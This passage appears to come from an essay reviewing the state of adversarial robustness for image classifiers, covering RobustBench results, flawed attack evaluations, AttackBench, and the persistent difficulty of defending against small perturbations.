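Researchers had largely stopped relying on MNIST. The RobustBench networks that Bunzel compared were for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Adversarial training had become feasible on ImageNet, though the computation it required still limited what researchers could do with it.

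Testing had improved, but unevenly. Public leaderboards gave researchers a common set of attacks and excluded defences that are hard to test, such as those with random or non-differentiable steps. Excluding them protects the rankings, but designers can still publish them elsewhere. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) reports that tests of attacks often use flawed methods, so a defender may pick a weak attack without knowing it. It presents AttackBench, a standard procedure for finding the attack implementations that best expose a model's worst case.

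Defenders still had to rule out every possible attack, while attackers needed to find only one that worked. Responding to a published defence had also come to take less work, some of which Carlini and colleagues automated with AI agents in 2025. Non-convexity remained an obstacle for any defence without a proof.

The evidence that robustness is inherently difficult had grown stronger on two points, the need for data and the loss of clean accuracy, but neither proves that high robustness is impossible. After a decade of work, Rando and colleagues called robustness to small changes "largely unsolved". The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench still failed on about a quarter of test images at 8/255, the perturbation limit the MIT group had used in 2017.
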